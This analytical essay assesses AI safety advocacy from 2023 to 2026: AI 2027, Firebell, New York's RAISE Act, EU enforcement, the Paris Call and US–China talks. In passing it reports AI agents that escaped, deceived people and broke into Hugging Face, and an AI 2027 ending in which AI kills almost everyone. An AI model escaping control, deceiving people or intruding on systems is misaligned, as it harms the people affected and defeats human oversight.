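In March 2025, 80,000 Hours decided to focus on AI that can match people at most tasks, which it thought might arrive within a few years. That summer it launched a video channel called AI in Context, while keeping its podcast, job board and careers advice. For years it had judged itself largely by how many people changed their plans because of its work. Those changes are slow to count, but they measure influence much better than video views do.

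The channel's first long video, which has had millions of views, dramatised *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo founded the project after leaving OpenAI. He and his fellow forecasters described, month by month, how one company might automate its own research, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their material to make it readable. *AI 2027* has two endings. In one, the companies race and AI kills almost everyone, and in the other they slow down in time to keep control.

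A scenario lets readers picture a sequence of events, which a probability does not, but they remember the predicted date as well as the danger. Kokotajlo's median forecast had already moved to 2028 when AI 2027 came out, and the team has since revised its dates in both directions. Because the year remains in the title, critics can call the project wrong whenever the team moves its dates later.

*AI 2027* also reached the White House. Vice-president JD Vance said in a May 2025 interview that he had read it. Asked whether the United States could pause if AI became too dangerous, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause. There is no sign that the scenario changed the administration's policy, and that summer the White House supported the moratorium on state AI laws.

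80,000 Hours addressed people in November 2026 who will never work on AI. Wiblin gave them videos to send to friends and asked them to post their opinions repeatedly on social media. He believes that somebody is paying for networks of fake accounts to make regulation look unpopular, and that journalists and officials who spend hours on X are fooled by them. If he is right, the number of posts can matter even if no single post persuades anyone. However, opponents could dismiss the genuine posts as a campaign because Wiblin asked for them in public.

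### Katja Grace's Firebell

Katja Grace, who asked in a 2022 essay why so few people had tried to slow AI down, is best known for surveying AI researchers. In the 2023 survey, the median answer to one question about the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5%, far below the Harvard audience's median.

In *Memo*, Grace (2026) proposed a group called Firebell on 17 November, and posted the plan online a week later to ask for criticism and potential members. Members would endorse a short statement that AI poses a dire threat and that this is an emergency, then "make noise" and recruit others. Grace's suggestions include raising the subject at Thanksgiving dinner, wearing bell-shaped earrings and ringing bells across a city at eight every evening. Members could share ideas in a private forum, and a leaderboard might show who had recruited the most people.

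The plan emphasises message discipline. Everyone would endorse the same statement, so Firebell should notice more easily than a broad coalition when its message is drifting. The plan also aims to raise salience, which polls suggest the issue lacks. But raising an alarm does not show politicians what to do, and a leaderboard would reward members for adding names even if those people never did anything else.

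Grace may also lose credibility as a researcher. The surveys are useful partly because people on all sides of the argument answer them and trust the results. The experiment with the fictional climate scientist suggests that a general warning does little harm to a scientist's credibility, but nobody tested a scientist who had founded a movement. Firebell could use Grace's research skills, because one proposal is to ring bells outside AI companies whenever they "step further into danger", and someone will have to decide when that has happened.

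## What each strategy has achieved since 2023

If a government passes an AI law the year after Firebell starts ringing its bells, Firebell's members will want to know whether they helped. Insiders have the same problem. Charbel guesses that about 90% of the policy work inside administrations is largely invisible, so outsiders can easily overlook it, but insiders can also claim credit for results that nobody else can check.

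### How to judge whether advocacy worked

Four checks help, although none is enough alone.

- Compare what advocates asked for with what officials adopted. Specific wording is better evidence than a general idea, because many people may suggest incident reporting but few will propose the same deadline.
- Check the timing. A letter sent after a decision cannot have caused it.
- Ask the people who decided. They know the most about their own reasons, but politicians would rather cite a principle than admit to giving in to pressure.
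- Look for rival causes, such as an election, a scandal or someone else's lobbying.

Whether a campaign caused a result can usually be answered only with a probability. Suppose a bill has a 40% chance of passing without a campaign and a 50% chance with one. If the campaign runs and the bill passes, there is a one in five chance that the campaign made the difference, because it added 10 of the 50 percentage points.

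Shares of credit also don't have to add up to 100%, because a result that needed both insiders and outsiders would have failed if either had been missing. Charbel accepts that outside pressure may have created opportunities for insiders, but adds that someone still had to take them.

### The RAISE Act, from draft to law

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act suits these checks because several versions of its text are public. State legislator Alex Bores, who wrote the bill, wanted to revive some of the ideas in California's SB 1047, according to Government Technology's *N.Y. State Bill Could Revive Dead California AI Bill*. Tech Brew's *Here's what's in the RAISE Act* (2025) reports that he wrote his first draft in August 2024 and sent it to all the major developers for comment. Governor Newsom did not veto SB 1047 until that September, so the veto cannot have prompted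 Bores to start.

The legislature passed the bill in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on the condition that lawmakers rewrite it, and signed the rewritten version in March 2026.

| | Earlier version, 2025 | Passed in June 2025 | After the March 2026 amendments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | No |
| Ban on deploying a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | Yes | No |
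| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger |
| Largest fine | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | The same | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Companies with the main duties | Those that have spent over $100 million on computing power for frontier models | The same | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
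| New office that can write further rules | No | No | Yes |

Legislators dropped the audits and the whistleblower protections before the bill reached Hochul. An earlier version contained both, but New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the text that lawmakers passed, has neither. Bores told Tech Brew that he had worked closely with people in industry on the details, which may be why legislators made these cuts. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's summary, wrongly attributes them to the March amendments.

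Within days of the bill's passage, NetChoice, a technology trade association, asked Hochul to veto it (Hedger, 2025, *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B*). A group backed by Andreessen Horowitz signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 and spent over $100,000 on digital advertising against this and other New York bills, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. Geoffrey Hinton and labour groups supported the bill, and 84% of New Yorkers backed it in a poll. On 12 December, more than 150 parents asked Hochul to sign the bill as passed, in a letter organised by The Tech Oversight Project (2025) and ParentsTogether.

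Neither side got everything it asked for. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that Hochul's opening offer was almost a copy of California's SB 53. Lawmakers negotiated some of their bill back. They got more detailed safety plans, a new state office with broader authority than California's law provides, and a 72-hour deadline instead of the 15 days Hochul had offered, but they lost the ban on deploying unsafe models.

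The deadline is the easiest result to attribute. It was in the lawmakers' bill, missing from Hochul's offer, and back in the final agreement, so the lawmakers' bargaining almost certainly restored it. The evidence that the parents' letter made a difference is weaker. In October, two months before the parents wrote, Transformer's sources already thought a veto was unlikely. Hochul signed the bill that the parents supported, but only after lawmakers had agreed to replace most of it the following year. The letter may have strengthened the lawmakers' bargaining position in the final week, but nobody involved seems to have said so.

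Hochul's explanation was that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). That could explain a clearer definition, but not fines a tenth of the size. Money is another possible explanation. The American Prospect reported that supporters of the bill held a fundraiser for Hochul, and that she appeared to have sided with the technology interests in the end. The San Francisco Public Press reported that Leading the Future, the industry's political network, donated to her re-election campaign.

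President Trump gave Governor Hochul a reason to sign some version of the RAISE Act. He announced his order against state AI laws while she was negotiating the bill (Transformer's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*), and when she signed it she contrasted herself with a federal government that she said did not care about the harms of AI. California's SB 53 gave her a text that the industry had already accepted. California's campaigners thus made a New York law easier to sign, but they also gave Hochul a weaker model to copy.

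Bores gave Transformer a different reason for writing the bill, saying that companies had not lived up to the spirit of their 2023 safety promises to the White House. Insiders had hoped those promises would change companies' behavior, but the promises seem to have been at least as useful for showing where companies fell short.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state's new AI oversight office hired its first full-time employee, the lawyer Marc Gilman, in September 2026 (Spangler (2026), *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The attorney general set up a unit to enforce the act in November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

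Illinois's 2026 law requires outside safety audits, which New York had dropped. It was the first law in the country to do so, according to the California State Senate. This fits Dickens's review of the field for the research group Rethink Priorities. After a brief look at historical examples, he thought weak regulation had led to stronger regulation more often than not, though he found examples of both outcomes. Encode lists the New York and Illinois laws among its wins. It did campaign for the RAISE Act, but its own list is not independent evidence of its influence.

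### The main outcomes

In this table, "strong" means documents or decision-makers confirm the link with advocacy. "Moderate" means the timing and content fit but something else could explain the result, and "weak" means there is little evidence beyond the timing.

| Outcome | Insider contribution | Outsider contribution | Evidence | Did it survive to December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's promise to pause, September 2023 | Company leaders and staff wrote it | None known | Strong | No, Anthropic dropped it in February 2026 |
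| US executive order, October 2023 | RAND staff helped draft it | Open letters had made AI risk news | Strong for insiders, weak for outsiders | No, Trump cancelled it in January 2025 |
| British AI Safety Institute, November 2023 | Company heads urged ministers to act | The same letters | Moderate | Yes, under a new name and without legal powers |
| EU rules for general-purpose models, December 2023 | Advocates advised lawmakers and officials | The letter calling for a pause | Moderate | Yes |
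| Defeat of the US moratorium on state laws, July 2025 | Lawyers found the flaw in the compromise | Populists and campaign groups mobilised callers | Strong for both together | Partly, since Trump has attacked state laws by other means |
| California's SB 53, September 2025 | Experts' report, and Encode's place in the negotiations | The public fight over SB 1047 | Moderate | Yes |
| Google's fuller safety reports, November 2025 | None known | PauseAI's protest and MPs' letter | Moderate | Yes for Gemini 3 |
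| New York's RAISE Act, December 2025 | Bores wrote it and lawmakers defended parts of it | Parents and campaign groups | Strong for insiders, weak for outsiders | Yes, but much weaker |
| Trump's order on testing models, June 2026 | Companies lobbied over its terms | Bannon and others asked for more and failed | Moderate | Yes, but it is voluntary |
| Illinois's audit law, 2026 | Encode, and complaints from OpenAI staff | Little known | Moderate | Yes |
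| Bills to ban superintelligence, by September 2026 | Briefings by ControlAI and MIRI | Public campaigns | Strong in Britain, moderate in the US | Neither has passed |
| Companies' promises of outside evaluation, September 2026 | Employees' letter | Jacob Coxon's resignation | Weak | So far |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Governments and companies agreed the text | None known | Weak | Too early to tell |
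| US–China dialogue on AI, September to November 2026 | Officials, and perhaps scientists | None known | Weak | Too early to tell |

The laws have lasted better than the companies' promises and the 2023 executive order, because a company or a president can withdraw a commitment alone, while repealing a law takes a legislative majority. But lawmakers had to cut a good deal from the New York and California bills to get them signed.

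### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, regulated particular uses of AI, such as software for hiring staff. It had no rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The Future of Life Institute and other groups asked lawmakers to add some. Leaving these models out was hard to defend after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

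Outsiders can point to unusually direct evidence that lawmakers responded to them. In April 2023, a dozen members of the European Parliament who were working on the EU's AI Act publicly answered the letter calling for a six-month pause. They thought parts of the letter were too alarmist but shared its main concern. They did not take up the pause, but promised to write rules for very powerful AI, a much more modest step.

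France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules that November, partly to protect European developers such as Mistral. In December, negotiators reached a compromise that requires every developer of a general-purpose model to document it. Developers of the most powerful models must also test for large-scale risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. According to Transformer, safety advocates working within regulatory bodies championed the act's requirements on transparency and red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults.

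A voluntary code of practice explains how companies can comply. Independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, drafted it with comments from about a thousand participants, and the Commission published it in July 2025, two months late. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

European companies lobbied for delays, and the EU later postponed parts of its AI Act. Rules for high-risk uses will now apply from December 2027 and August 2028, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models still began on schedule on 2 August 2026, so people worried about catastrophic risk lost less from the delays than people worried about unfair hiring software.

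The Commission can now inspect models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when those powers began (Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Commission sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By late November it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*), but there is no sign yet of a fine.

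### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and promised to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) notes that the call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

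In some ways this is less than companies had already promised. At the Seoul summit in 2024, 16 companies, including Google and Meta, agreed to define what level of risk is intolerable and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Sharing alerts could be useful, because a company that learns how a rival's agent escaped can check its own systems for the same weakness.

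The French Center for AI Safety advises French officials, but that is not evidence that it influenced the Call. Outsiders have no clear claim to credit either, since the Call contains none of the halts or bans they have asked for.

### The talks between the United States and China

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, President Biden and President Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Chinese and Western scientists had begun meeting privately in 2023 to discuss limits on dangerous AI, somewhat as Evgeny Velikhov's visitors had done with nuclear tests. There is little public evidence that the scientists' meetings shaped the presidents' agreement.

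The talks became more ambitious in 2026. After a summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue and a channel for discussing AI incidents (Axios, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details. In its account, China said the two countries should keep AI under human control (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*).

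The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America pointed out that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this. If Bessent is right, the agreement goes well beyond nuclear weapons, but neither government can hold the other to it without published wording.

Advocates of a treaty can welcome the talks, because a halt would need both countries. But the talks are a poor match on the first of the four checks. Outsiders have asked for a ban on superintelligence and inspectors to enforce it, while the two governments have so far agreed mainly to keep talking. Each government would also have reasons to want a way of discussing accidents even if there were no advocacy movement.

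### Did events do more than advocates?

Charbel thinks Anthropic's announcement of Mythos and its dispute with the Pentagon did far more to alert policymakers than any open letter has. This is the strongest rival explanation for what governments did in 2026.

AI's hacking ability rose very fast that year. In April, Mythos became the first model to beat a small, weakly defended test network built by the UK AI Security Institute. By 1 December, two OpenAI models had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, as it reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026). The newer model's median cost was $168. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, no one was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access. Even so, the results could alarm officials who didn't accept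 any theory about superintelligence.

Governments also seem to have adopted policies more in response to events than to advocates. Trump's June order, for example, concerns hacking, a danger that Mythos had just made vivid. Charbel noticed in his own work that policymakers took cyberattacks more seriously after Mythos, but not yet biological weapons or loss of control.

Some politicians have given events as their reason for acting. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, promised to keep seeking an international agreement despite American resistance, citing the AI agents that had escaped and deceived people over the summer. The EU also supports a proposal by Finland and Norway, joined by 20 other countries, for a global organisation to monitor AI safety (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

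But the timing can also make events look more important than they were. The EU gained its enforcement powers days after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, but lawmakers had set that date in 2024. New York announced its first AI regulator amid the same alarm, but Hochul had signed the amendments creating the office before Anthropic announced Mythos. California's law and the RAISE Act also predated the incidents, so neither was a response to them.

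These governments all learned of the same incidents, but they responded differently. The EU already had a law, so it could send OpenAI formal questions within weeks. New York was hiring staff because it had a law too. Britain had no such law, and its government still declined to pass one. The White House relied mostly on voluntary agreements with companies. The incidents may have made all these governments more willing to act, but earlier advocacy had a lot to do with which of them had the power to do so.

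Politicians also learn about events only if somebody discloses them. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned about the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post. OpenAI could have said less. Incident-reporting rules are a modest demand, but they make it harder for a company to conceal the next incident. Similarly, the British institute's tests turned a vague impression that models were getting better at hacking into a result that ministers could understand.

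Events therefore seem to have had more influence over when governments acted and which danger they worried about, while advocates seem to have had more influence over the wording that was ready to use. For example, in September, with rogue agents in the news, Hochul said New York could investigate an AI "kill switch", an idea that two members of Congress had already put into a bill in July. The ability to shut a model down had also been part of SB 1047, two years before the incidents made the idea sound urgent.

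### Where the money and staff go

A strategy with little money may achieve little even if it works well. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that 30 to 60 people worldwide decide on AI safety grants and together direct hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Hazell expects the total to pass $1 billion soon.

According to Rethink Priorities' summary of Dickens's review, work to get safety ideas adopted, such as drafting laws and persuading officials, receives less than 10% as much funding as research. Dickens also cites an estimate, based on LinkedIn profiles, that AI governance has about three researchers for every advocate. Both figures are rough, and neither separates insiders from outsiders. Much of what Dickens counts as advocacy, including briefing policymakers, is insider work, so protest groups must receive only part of the small amount of advocacy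 funding.

According to its accounts, MIRI spent $3.8 million on outreach in 2025. If grantmakers gave out $300 million that year, MIRI's outreach spending was equivalent to just over 1% of that. Leading the Future, by contrast, claims to have raised $140 million. These comparisons leave out what AI companies pay their own safety staff. Including that pay would tilt the balance further towards insiders.

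Vael Gates surveyed grassroots AI safety groups in November 2026, but the groups largely wrote the survey themselves, so it is weak evidence of what they have achieved.

Dickens argues that advocacy is short of money and should get more, because research reduces risk only if governments and companies act on it. This is persuasive for briefing officials and drafting bills, where the table lists several results with strong evidence, but less clearly so for protest. Protest groups may have few confirmed results because they have little money, but grantmakers may also have given them little because they expected few results. Because so few people make the grants, a shared mistake about protest could go uncorrected for years.
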